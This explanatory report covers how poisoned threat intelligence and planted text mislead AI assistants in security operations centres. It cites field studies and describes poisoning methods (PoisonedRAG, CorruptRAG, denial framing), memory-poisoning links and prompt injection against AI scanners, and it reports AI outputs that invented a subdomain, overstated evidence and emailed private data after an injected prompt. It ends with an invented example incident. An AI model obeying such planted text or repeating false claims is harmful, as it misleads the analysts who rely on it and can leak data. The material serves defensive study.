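# Poisoned Threat Intelligence in AI Assistants for Security Operations Centres

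## What a private AI assistant does in a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. SOC analysts have used large language models to answer questions at work since at least 2023. Some organisations have since built private assistants, which serve one organisation only, run on its own servers or in a dedicated cloud, and can read its internal data. Such an assistant searches logs, internal notes and threat intelligence (information about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure), then writes an answer or a draft report from what it finds. Errors in those sources can carry into the answer, which gives attackers a reason to plant false text there, a tactic researchers call poisoning.

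Many SOCs work in tiers. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps in a Security Operations Center* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) reports fieldwork at a university SOC where the tier-1 analysts are students. They take alerts from a queue, look up the addresses and domains involved, write down what they find, and either close each alert or pass it to tier 2. Tier-2 analysts, who have wider access to internal systems, investigate what tier 1 could not settle and decide on the response.

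Much of this work uses two kinds of platform. A SIEM (security information and event management) system collects logs from across the organisation and raises an alert when events match a rule. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) system runs playbooks, which are scripted responses to certain kinds of alert, such as disabling an account, blocking an address or opening a ticket. According to *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, both are meant to show defenders more of what happens on their network and let them respond sooner. The practitioner volume of that guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), lists the risks of automation among the challenges.

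### One alert, from detection to report

On 19 November 2025, a detection system at the university raised an alert about a machine on the campus network. The machine's traffic matched the signature of a backdoor called SteamCleanup and was going to a suspected command-and-control server, which attackers use to send orders to infected computers. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou gave the ticket to an AI agent they had built. The agent is a language model that can call a set of lookup tools and reads each result before choosing the next call.

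For triage, the agent pulled the matching network logs from Splunk, a log-search product, and then queried VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the IP address behind it. To investigate, the agent searched a second log system for the machine's internal address. It looked that address up in the DHCP records, which show which machine held an address at a given time, and then found the machine's owner in the staff and student directory. Finally, it wrote a report concluding that the machine was probably compromised and recommending that the SOC isolate it and block the domain and IP address.

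Isolating and blocking are forms of containment, which means stopping an attack from spreading. The agent could only recommend them. In this SOC, tier 2 decides on the response, and an analyst then records the outcome in the ticket. Other SOCs link more of these steps together, and Ceraku (2026) warns in *RAG-H*, a proposal for hardening such assistants, that a wrong answer can pass into SOAR playbooks.

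An analyst has several things to question before anyone isolates a computer. The agent's report called the domain a "confirmed" command-and-control host because 17 of 95 scanners flagged it. It also described repeated connections as malicious beaconing (an infected machine contacting its controller for instructions), but ordinary software often connects repeatedly too, so the analyst would want to see the timing. The DHCP entry printed in the paper is timestamped 84 seconds after the alert's first sighting. This is probably a routine renewal, but it is still worth checking because a wrong match would mean isolating someone else's computer.

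In another ticket from the same SOC, an alert warned of a possible SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request. The agent took the matching signature and some VirusTotal detections as strong evidence, classed the alert as malicious, and recommended isolating the host and blocking the outside address. The analyst then told it to look at the actual traffic, which had been in the logs from the start. The request was for an image file whose name contained "Reverse(1)", and it included no database command. The agent changed its conclusion to a likely false positive.

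### How analysts use assistants now

Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, which monitors security for other companies. In 31% of queries, the largest group, they asked about commands, mostly what a given command does. In another 22%, they asked the model to write or improve text such as incident descriptions, and 11% were about code, scripts and search patterns. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model for understanding and context and made the decisions themselves.

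The analysts probably did not want verdicts, but they may have received something close to them. When the researchers looked at answers to questions about commands, they found that the model often inferred the command's purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour. For example, an answer explaining that a command tries to log in as another user without a password gives the analyst most of a verdict. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were correct. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, but leaving that person out did not change the order of the ten most common tasks.

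GPT-4 in that study had no access to the internet or to the SOC's systems, so it saw only what analysts typed or pasted. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that gathers its own evidence. Two doctoral researchers spent about fourteen months as tier-1 analysts in a large university's SOC, built the assistant, called the Companion, around that work, and opened it to experienced colleagues for the last four months. When an analyst supplies a ticket number, the Companion runs the lookups and drafts a report with an assessment, the evidence and a recommended action. The analyst then edits the draft and files it under their own name. Every report includes a verdict, whereas analysts at eSentire had to ask GPT-4 for one.

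Six analysts ran 108 tickets through the Companion between 29 April and 31 July 2026. They kept all or part of its text on 98 of them (91%). They agreed with its verdict on 72 (67%) and kept its recommended action on 74 (69%). On the other 34, they deleted the recommended action without replacing it, often leaving the rest of the draft nearly unchanged.

A lack of local knowledge explains a good part of the gap. The Companion called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from a single signature for Cloudflare tunnels, which make a machine reachable from outside without a public address. Students often set these up, but the Companion could not look that up with any of its tools. On seven tickets, the Companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues count one as a clear error, because the alert had linked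 to a malware sample as background reading and the Companion reported the sample as though it were on the machine. They regard the other six as judgement calls.

Analysts hardly used the Companion at first. It presented its lookup results as text, and analysts would not rely on them even though they were correct. One insisted on rerunning the lookups by hand. In late May the researchers added screenshots of the web pages behind each lookup. Use then rose from almost nothing to 47.9% of the SOC's tickets over the last four weeks measured. A screenshot from the lookup tool is good evidence that the model did not invent the result, but it doesn't show whether the page itself is correct. The researchers put the time saved at 30–50% for the three heaviest users, but this figure is rough because it relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long tickets take by hand.

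Analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. In one case the Companion had named a suspicious subdomain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it came from. Banstola and colleagues take the catch as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. That may be right, but nobody independently reworked the tickets, so any invention that an analyst missed would have gone uncounted. To lower the chance of missed errors, the researchers had also given access only to analysts whom the SOC's managers judged more experienced, so a team of newcomers might do worse.

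### How the assistant finds its text

A language model on its own answers from its training, which stopped at some date and did not include the organisation's internal notes. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first searches a store of documents, the knowledge base, for relevant passages and the model then answers from them. Alhuzali (2025) built one such system, RAGIntel, and gives its settings in *LLM-powered threat intelligence*.

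RAGIntel's knowledge base consists of pages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker groups, tools and techniques. The system processes these pages before anyone asks a question. It cuts them into passages of 2,000 characters, then into passages of 500, with a little overlap so that text at a boundary keeps some context. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, with similar vectors for passages about similar things.

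When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the system ranks the passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction. The standard measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The dot product q · d multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The length ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in q. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles, which counts as no similarity.

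Suppose an analyst asks whether a domain is a command-and-control server, and the question's vector is (2, 2, 1), with length 3. This vector is invented for the arithmetic, and real ones have hundreds of numbers.

| Passage | Vector | Dot product | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post claiming the domain belongs to a harmless backup product | (6, 3, 2) | 20 | 7 | 20 / 21 = 0.95 |
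| Vendor report listing the domain as a command-and-control server | (8, 4, 1) | 25 | 9 | 25 / 27 = 0.93 |
| Internal note on renewing the company's own domain names | (1, 4, 8) | 18 | 9 | 18 / 27 = 0.67 |

The vendor report has the largest dot product, but dividing by length puts it second, behind the forum post. A system that keeps the top two passages therefore gives the model two contradictory documents, while one that keeps only the top passage gives it just the forum post. The formula doesn't account for who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

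RAGIntel combines this ranking with an ordinary keyword search, merges the results into a list of ten passages, reorders them and passes the best three to the model, which uses them to answer the question. Retrieval can go wrong even when no document has been poisoned. On questions about which attack techniques were involved in 60 detailed attack descriptions, RAGIntel's passages scored 0.790 for relevance on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored 0.340 on the same kind of question for 229 shorter descriptions, and 0.091 on questions about which group was responsible. Alhuzali attributes the last score partly to naming, since one report may call a group "Fancy Bear" and another may call it "APT28", and partly to different groups behaving alike.

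Ceraku points out that the basic pipeline treats everything it retrieves as equally authoritative. This is a poor assumption for threat intelligence, because a knowledge base may contain both MITRE ATT&CK and unvetted blog posts.

The Companion calls tools that each return a record, a log extract or a web page, rather than ranking passages by vector similarity. For the model, the difference is smaller than it sounds, because in both designs it writes from somebody else's text.

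### What "private" protects

"Private" describes where the model runs and who can see the data. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), an interview study with 25 practitioners, distinguishes a dedicated company cloud from a model on the company's own hardware, as practitioners do. The Companion is self-hosted. It ran an open-weight model on a single machine inside the SOC, so internal addresses, device names and the identities of students and staff never left the university's network. eSentire instead protected its data with a contract under which OpenAI deleted the data after 30 days and did not train on it, and a policy that forbade analysts to enter confidential material.

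Even a self-hosted assistant doesn't keep everything confidential. To check an outside address against a reputation service, it has to send the address to that service, whose operator can then see that someone is asking about it, though this hardly matters for most alerts.

The larger gap is that incoming information may be false. The Companion's tools include reputation services, threat-intelligence providers and general web search, all of which return content written by outsiders. Running the model locally does not correct a vendor report that was wrong when it arrived. Alhuzali states that RAGIntel assumes its source records are accurate and complete, and acknowledges that drawing on a curated catalogue such as MITRE ATT&CK lowers the risk of planted falsehoods without removing it.

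The Companion's designers also limited the damage by making all its tools read-only, so a bad run cannot block an address, disable an account or close a ticket. It can still produce a draft, and the analyst filed the Companion's text essentially word for word on 35 of the 108 tickets.

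## Which of the assistant's sources an attacker can write to

An attacker can change an assistant's answers by planting text in a source it reads, without breaking into the assistant itself. Untrusted data influences the output as soon as a system includes it in a query, according to Johann Rehberger, who researches attacks on language models (Help Net Security, *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*, 2026). Planted text can give false information or contain instructions. The model may follow those instructions as if its operator had given them, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as well as they can prevent SQL injection, because language models do not inherently distinguish data from instructions. A SOC therefore needs to know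 who can write to each source.

### Listing the sources

Identifying the sources an attacker can write to starts with a list of everything the assistant reads. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Arazzi, Arikkat and colleagues, 2023) says that teams collect intelligence from open feeds, commercial providers, internal logs, social media, news articles and hacker forums. An assistant may also read tickets, wiki pages, email and its own stored notes.

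Building the list from the system's configuration is safer than building it from memory, because the configuration shows which folders and feeds the search index takes in, which tools the model can call, and whether it saves anything between conversations. There may be no existing list. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported in *AI risk and resilience* (2026) that the AI projects it assessed generally had no register of applications or of how their components connect.

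For each source, the team then asks who can write to it, how much effort or money that would take, how long the text would stay, and who would notice. The list of who can write has to include people with no account. Outsiders can't log in to the log server, but they choose much of the text it stores, such as the addresses they request and the usernames they try. The image file name behind the university SOC's SQL injection alert was also text of this kind. As far as anyone knows, nobody planted it, but an attacker can choose file names too.

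The entries below are judgements about a typical organisation, and a team should replace them with its own.

| Source | Who can write to it | Cost to an attacker | How long the text stays | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open blogs and feeds | Anyone with a website or an account | Almost nothing; more for an account with a good history | Until the publisher removes it, or longer if the index keeps a copy | Other researchers, if the site has readers |
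| Vendor reports | The vendor's staff; indirectly, anyone who can feed the vendor false samples | High for direct access, lower through samples | Often years | The vendor, its customers and its competitors |
| Community sharing platforms | Any member, and on some platforms anyone who registers | Low to moderate, depending on how the platform admits members | Until the entry expires or someone corrects it | Members who investigate the same item |
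| Internal wikis and tickets | Staff, contractors and anyone with a stolen account; outsiders, where tickets copy their text | One ordinary account, or nothing where tickets copy outside text | Often years | The page's owner, if it still has one |
| Logs | Anyone whose traffic reaches a monitored system | One request | The retention period, often months | Almost nobody, unless an alert points to the entry |
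| Email | Anyone who knows an address | One message | Until someone deletes it or the retention period ends | The recipient or the mail filter |
| The assistant's stored memory | Anyone who can get the assistant to save a sentence, including through a link or document | One click by a user, or one document that the assistant reads | Until someone deletes it or it expires | Only a person who opens the list of memories |

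The costs are upper limits, because sources copy from one another. A vendor may base a report on samples that strangers uploaded, and a ticket may quote an email. An attacker who poisons the email gains the ticket's credibility at no extra cost, and so needs to pay only for the cheapest source upstream.

Internal sources deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Mandiant found that language models make old mistakes in file permissions easy to exploit, because a search brings up sensitive files that users should not be able to open or change. An attacker with one stolen account gets that user's access to those files.

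Mandiant has seen SOCs ask AI to review the last 30 or more days of closed tickets for patterns, which makes each of those tickets a source. Some may contain an assistant's draft that an analyst filed nearly unchanged, as happened with the Companion. If a SOC indexes these tickets, the assistant can later retrieve a wrong answer that looks like the team's own finding.

### False threat intelligence before assistants

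Researchers studied this problem before SOCs had chat assistants. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (Khurana, Mittal and Joshi, 2018) looks at systems that mine Reddit, Twitter and blogs for news of software vulnerabilities. Defenders read these sources because a vulnerability often appears there before it reaches the official US database.

Khurana and colleagues described several ways to abuse that habit. An attacker could invent a flaw in Firefox to waste defenders' time, or misdescribe a real flaw so that defenders guard against the wrong attack. An attacker could also deny that a real flaw exists, which the researchers called "negative" intelligence. For a SOC assistant, denial is probably the most dangerous of these, because an analyst who believes it may close a real alert.

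Their proposed defence was to score each post's credibility. They collected 14,500 posts from security forums on Reddit and had graduate students label a sample. After they dropped posts on which the students disagreed too much, 953 credible posts and 253 non-credible ones remained. The system turned each post into a vector and measured its distance from the centre of each group:

score = 1 − d₁ / (d₁ + d₂)

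Here d₁ is the distance from the credible group and d₂ the distance from the non-credible group. A post at distance 1 from the first and 2 from the second scores 0.67. A second model used the post's age, length and links, and the account's history. Together, the two models classified 71.5% of a balanced set correctly, where guessing would get about 50%, and they labelled about 26% of the non-credible posts as credible.

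Even that result may overstate how well the method works, because an attacker who knows the signs of credibility can imitate them. Longer and older posts scored well, as did links to reputable sites and accounts with many points from other users. A patient attacker can acquire all of these, and one who steals an account also gets its history. Khurana and colleagues cited the hijacking of the Associated Press's Twitter account, when a false report of explosions at the White House took 145 points off the Dow Jones index in two minutes.

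In 2021, Ranade, Piplai, Mittal, Joshi and colleagues tested whether security professionals could recognise machine-written threat intelligence. For *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, they further trained GPT-2, an early and small language model, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports on attacker groups. They then gave it the first sentence of each of 56 real texts and had it write the rest. One fake described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Russian, though some of what followed was true.

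Ten professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 28 real texts and 28 fakes. They could not use a search engine, and nobody saw both a real text and the fake made from its opening. They judged 220 of the 280 fakes (79%) and 206 of the 280 real texts (74%) to be true. The paper reports their accuracy as 36.8%, but its counts give 266 correct answers out of 560, or 47.5%, which is close to guessing. The participants seem to have believed most of what they read, real or fake.

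Working analysts could do better, because they can look things up and see who published a report. The test is closer to the situation of the model in a basic RAG system, which may receive a passage with little sign of where it came from. Today's models also write far better than GPT-2. Janku, Xiao and Caris write in *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence* that false intelligence has never been easier to produce, and that research on detecting it has not kept up.

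Ranade and colleagues also fed a fake, garbled account of the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers had compromised a widely used network-management product, to software that builds a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. The software recorded "clicks an icon" as one of the campaign's attack methods, and a query about the campaign then returned it alongside true entries. A reader might have noticed the clumsy sentence in the original text, but the graph entry did not preserve that wording.

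By then, somebody had already poisoned a real source, VirusTotal. McAfee researchers noticed an unusual rise in samples of one ransomware family there. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the samples shared the same compile time, and the researchers found that someone had used a code-altering tool called "metame" to turn one original file into many variants. Some of these could not run.

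Several security vendors nevertheless began to classify the files as that ransomware, according to *added VirusTotal case-study*, which added the episode to a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Vendors who learn from the same uploads can make the same mistake, so the 17 detections in the SteamCleanup case may reflect far fewer than 17 independent judgements. The error in the VirusTotal episode made broken files look dangerous. An attacker hiding an intrusion would need to make something dangerous look harmless, and the episode doesn't show that this is as easy.

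### What attackers have done outside the laboratory

Many assistants have a memory, a set of notes kept between conversations. Some of the best-documented attempts to alter it in 2026 came from ordinary businesses. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in links in email traffic, all meant to do this for promotional purposes. Many of the links were behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

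One prompt contained an instruction to remember a security vendor as an authority on security research. If that worked in a SOC, the assistant might favour the vendor's reports for months. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a site may trust its comment section too, where anyone can post.

Microsoft counted attempts rather than altered memories, and found that the effect varied between assistants and over time. The links it describes led to public assistants such as Copilot and ChatGPT. A private assistant that stores no memory, or doesn't accept prompts from links, is safe from this method. A team can look for attempts by searching email and web logs for links to AI assistants that include prompts with words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

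Criminals do not yet seem to use memory poisoning much. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, told IT Pro for *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that researchers are still the main people demonstrating it. He expects attackers to use it to persist quietly in a system, since a false fact can resurface weeks later without any malware running.

Attackers have tried to influence AI tools that inspect code. In March 2026, Mandiant responded to incidents linked to TeamPCP, a criminal group also known as UNC6780. The group used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and security scanners built on language models, according to Help Net Security's summary of Mandiant's findings, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

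Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that TeamPCP also claimed to have compromised the code repositories of several widely used tools, including the vulnerability scanner Trivy. The attackers used that access to steal cloud credentials. Someone who controls a scanner's code could also change its findings, so the scanner belongs on the list of sources for any SOC whose assistant reads its results.

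Two similar attempts targeted automated reviewers. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company's researchers found scripts on its platform containing text meant to mislead its AI-based detection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach* reports that in late 2025 the security firm Koi Security found text with the same purpose in a malicious package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Koi's own system flagged the package despite the text.

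The closest observed case to poisoned threat intelligence involves Telegram, where many security teams monitor criminal channels. Dataminr, which sells threat alerts, reports that TeamPCP placed instructions invisible to human reviewers in monitored Telegram content. A team that copies such messages into its knowledge base also copies the instructions. This is one vendor's account, and planting an instruction does not mean that a SOC's assistant will follow it.

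### What defenders have demonstrated themselves

After finding the scripts, Cloudflare tested seven models on 100 scripts that it knew to be malicious or abusive and to which it had added misleading comments, making 18,400 calls. With as few as 20 comments, one cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. When the comments made up less than 1% of a file, detection across all the models fell to 53%. With more than 1,000 comments, detection by some models rose again.

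File size affected detection more than persuasive comments did. The models caught only 12–18% of malicious files over 3 MB, regardless of the comments, because harmless library code crowded out the few malicious lines. An attacker might therefore do better to hide malicious code in a large file than to add comments meant to mislead the model.

Mandiant's testers used a permissions flaw in a client's application to store a prompt in a user's profile. The AI agent then emailed private data to the testers every time that user logged in. A team could easily leave a profile field off the list of sources because it looks like a harmless setting.

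There appears to be no confirmed public case of a SOC closing a real alert or shutting down a healthy system because poisoned intelligence misled its assistant. This is only weakly reassuring, because when an analyst closes a real alert because of a false report, the ticket looks like any other false positive, and a SOC that later discovered the mistake would have little reason to publish it.

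## How a false report becomes a wrong answer

A false document planted in a source changes what an assistant tells an analyst only if it meets two conditions, which *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The document meets the retrieval condition if the search returns it for the analyst's question. It meets the generation condition if it leads the model to give the attacker's answer once it is part of the model's input.

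### Why a few documents can be enough

A large knowledge base gives little protection. If the search keeps the five passages with the highest cosine similarity to the question, it keeps a planted one whenever fewer than five others score higher, so a million documents on other subjects make no difference.

Zou and colleagues built each planted text in two parts. The first was the question itself, which helped the text match that question in a search. The second was a short passage, written by a language model, that stated the false answer as fact. They needed no access to the knowledge base, the search system or the assistant's model.

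On Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, the search returned every planted text that contained only the question, but the model gave the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. When the planted texts contained only the false passage, the search returned about half of them, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, another Wikipedia-based set, the false passage alone worked every time. A plain false article on the right subject may therefore work without any tuning.

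The attacker has to guess the question, but this is fairly easy in a SOC. An attacker who chooses the domain that a piece of malware contacts can expect an analyst to ask whether that domain is malicious. The exact wording matters little. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions in the Natural Questions dataset, the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87%.

### Attacks on older models

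Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended answer appears. Zou and colleagues measured it on 100 questions from each of three collections: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, which uses web documents. The knowledge bases held 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages respectively, and the researchers planted five texts for each question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. The rates for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Vicuna were between 88% and 98%.

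All of these models are now old, and the test also favoured the attacker. The search returned five passages and the attacker had planted five texts, so the model often saw no genuine passage. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that such a test measures whether a model follows the attacker's text, but not how well it weighs conflicting evidence.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage with an attack called CorruptRAG, which plants one text per question and leaves room for four genuine passages. The planted text describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as newly confirmed, because models tend to favour recent information. One variant uses a fixed template, and the other uses a language model to rewrite the template as fluent prose.

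CorruptRAG succeeded on 84–98% of questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. PoisonedRAG, when restricted to one text and given no access to the search system, succeeded on 52–83% with the same models. CorruptRAG's results hardly changed when the search returned 30 passages instead of five.

A single poisoned text was so effective partly because few relevant passages competed with it. When Zhang and colleagues checked 50 of the Natural Questions without any poisoning, most had fewer than three relevant passages among the five retrieved. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by an overlapping team (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the success rate of CorruptRAG's fluent variant fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20% as the team added correct texts to the knowledge base in two stages.

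Much of that fall seems to have happened during the search. The benchmark's score for retrieving planted texts, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.95 to 0.17 as the added texts displaced them in the search results. For a SOC, this means that a malware family with dozens of reports is harder to lie about than a domain registered last week.

### Tests on newer models

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested both attacks on eight models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash, with one planted text per question. The table shows some of these results alongside the earlier ones. All CorruptRAG figures are for the fluent variant.

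| Attack and study | Model | Planted texts per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues | PaLM 2 | 5 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| PoisonedRAG, Zhang, Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1 | 52% | 67% | 61% |
| PoisonedRAG, Zhurekbay and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 1 | 46% | 46% | 30% |
| CorruptRAG, Zhang, Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1 | 85% | 89% | 88% |
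| CorruptRAG, Zhurekbay and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1 | 44% | 57% | 36% |
| CorruptRAG, Zhurekbay and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 1 | 82% | 91% | 80% |
| CorruptRAG, Zhurekbay and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 1 | 76% | 91% | 69% |
| CorruptRAG, Zhurekbay and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-flash | 1 | 60% | 49% | 46% |

Newer models are still vulnerable, sometimes more so than older ones. In the DenialRAG tests, the CorruptRAG attack worked much better on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 than on GPT-4o.

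The two sets of CorruptRAG results for GPT-4o show the risk of comparing figures across studies. Both teams used the same search model, the same three collections and five retrieved passages, yet one measured 85–89% and the other 36–57%. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly without poisoning, which probably explains part of the gap.

An attack success rate can also overstate how often an attack works. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) distinguish mentioning an answer from endorsing it. A response that reported the false claim and then rejected it would be useful to an analyst, but a simple text match would count it as a success for the attacker. When Zou and colleagues checked some of their results by hand, the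 attack success rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

The DenialRAG tests covered models from Mistral, Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek, but none from Anthropic or Google. In the 2025 benchmark, Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted poisoning markedly better than the other models they tested. This is encouraging, but it is a single result for an older model.

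The design of the system around the model also affects how often the attack succeeds. Korn used GPT-5-mini throughout and planted one CorruptRAG text for each of 921 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The attack succeeded on 81.9% of questions in a basic RAG system that retrieved ten passages, but on only 24.4% in a recursive design, where the model uses code to inspect and compare a much larger body of text. The 81.9% is close to the 83% that Zhurekbay and colleagues measured for the same model and collection. Without poisoning, both of Korn's systems answered about 92% of questions correctly.

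These tests mostly ask about general knowledge, where the model may remember the right answer from training. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) tested AI agents on security material. The researchers asked the agents to exploit vulnerabilities, gave them a knowledge base of 8,651 security write-ups to search, and planted false write-ups that each took 30 to 60 minutes to produce.

An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was given false claims in eleven cases involving real vulnerabilities. It rejected the claims in three well-documented cases, including Log4Shell. It accepted all seven claims about how software behaves when it runs, in cases where the vulnerability became public after the model's training ended. An earlier model had accepted the remaining claim, about the Redis database, but Opus 4.6 had enough knowledge of Redis to reject it.

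Park and colleagues conclude that an agent can reject a false claim if the claim contradicts its training or something it can inspect. Otherwise, it tends to accept the claim. The sample is small, and in some tests the researchers withheld correct write-ups that would have competed with the false one. Still, a SOC assistant assessing a new domain is in much the same position, because its training probably contains nothing about the domain, and network logs show the connections but not who owns the other end.

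Telling agents to separate claims they can check from claims they cannot may help. In five challenge tasks where agents had accepted the planted claim every time, this instruction reduced acceptance to zero or nearly zero. However, those tasks included source code that the agents could rely on instead, and an unfamiliar domain may have nothing comparable.

### Why a false claim is harder to catch than a hidden command

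Hidden instructions often work too, but a detector can look for them because threat reports don't normally contain instructions to a language model.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a language model as a detector. It caught 95% of planted commands and wrongly flagged 1% of clean material. When tested on CorruptRAG's false claims, it caught only 10% and wrongly flagged 20% of clean material, so it was more likely to flag a clean text than a poisoned one. They also added a defensive instruction to the model's prompt. This lowered the success rate of planted commands from 78% to 63%, but both variants of CorruptRAG still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

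A false claim looks like a true one. Many domains belong to backup vendors, so a sentence that attributes one more domain to such a vendor does not look suspicious. Checking the claim requires information from outside the document, such as a contract or a record of what the company has installed.

Writing quality doesn't help much to identify planted texts either. Zou and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and found that it could not reliably separate planted texts from genuine ones. The false passages read smoothly because a language model had written them.

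The most persuasive false claims also address the evidence against them. Zhurekbay and colleagues designed an attack, DenialRAG, that names the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. Removing this denial lowered the attack's average success rate across four models by 17 percentage points. A SOC should therefore carefully check any document that says a domain is safe and explains why earlier reports flagged it, although genuine corrections do the same.

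### Four kinds of wrong answer

An indicator of compromise is a technical trace, such as a domain, an IP address or a file hash, that suggests an intrusion. Calling a malicious indicator safe is usually the most damaging mistake, because the attacker stays in the network and nothing prompts anyone to look again. The agents in *Poisoned Playbooks* made a similar error in four of nine challenge tasks, where they dismissed a real vulnerability because a planted write-up described it as impractical to exploit.

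The opposite mistake is to call a safe indicator malicious. An analyst may then isolate a healthy server or block an address that the business needs, so the attacker causes an outage without breaking into anything. People who lose access to a system tend to complain quickly, so analysts probably discover this error sooner. Repeated false alarms gradually use up analysts' time and make them less inclined to act on the next alert.

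An assistant can also name the wrong attacker, as in the machine-written report that described the Chinese group APT41 as Russian. Investigators who accept the name will search for that group's usual tools and may overlook the ones actually in use. If the organisation repeats the name to the police, a regulator or the press, the error is much harder to take back. Attribution is easy to manipulate because there is often little genuine evidence.

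Finally, the assistant may identify the problem correctly but recommend a weakened remedy. For example, it might tell the analyst to reset a stolen password but not to end the sessions the attacker already has open. The team then records the incident as resolved. This could be the hardest error to notice, since most of the answer is right.

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested how readily five models pass on bad security advice by giving them planted texts containing harmful recommendations, such as switching off authentication during emergency recovery. Over 15 scenarios per model, the harmful content reached the answer in 46.7% of cases with GPT-5.3, 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% with Llama 4. Thornton detected it mainly by matching text. When a second model judged the answers for safety, it found a violation in only one of Claude's 15 answers, so Claude may often have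 repeated the content while warning against it.

Thornton gave the planted texts directly to the models, so this did not test whether a search would retrieve them. The attack requires two documents to appear together. In a separate test on 67,941 posts from a security forum, a vector search returned both in 38% of attempts.

### An invented incident

The following incident is invented, including its names and numbers. A monitoring system at a mid-sized company raises an alert because a finance server is contacting an unfamiliar domain, vaultsync.example, every 60 seconds. The domain belongs to attackers who have infected the server. The analyst on duty doesn't know this and asks the company's private assistant whether the domain is malicious.

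Some weeks earlier, the attackers had put up a website for a fictitious backup vendor. A notice on its support page lists vaultsync.example as the vendor's domain and states that its software checks in once a minute. An open feed copied the notice automatically, and a member of a community sharing platform quoted it in good faith. The company's knowledge base takes in all three sources.

The search keeps five passages. The table also shows the one that came sixth.

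| Rank | Passage | Names the domain? | Similarity to the question | Reaches the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notice on the false vendor's support page | Yes | 0.93 | Yes |
| 2 | Open feed's copy of the notice | Yes | 0.92 | Yes |
| 3 | Community platform entry quoting the notice | Yes | 0.89 | Yes |
| 4 | Two-year-old threat report on related infrastructure | No | 0.78 | Yes |
| 5 | Internal asset record for the finance server | No | 0.74 | Yes |
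| 6 | List of address ranges from the same threat report | No | 0.71 | No |

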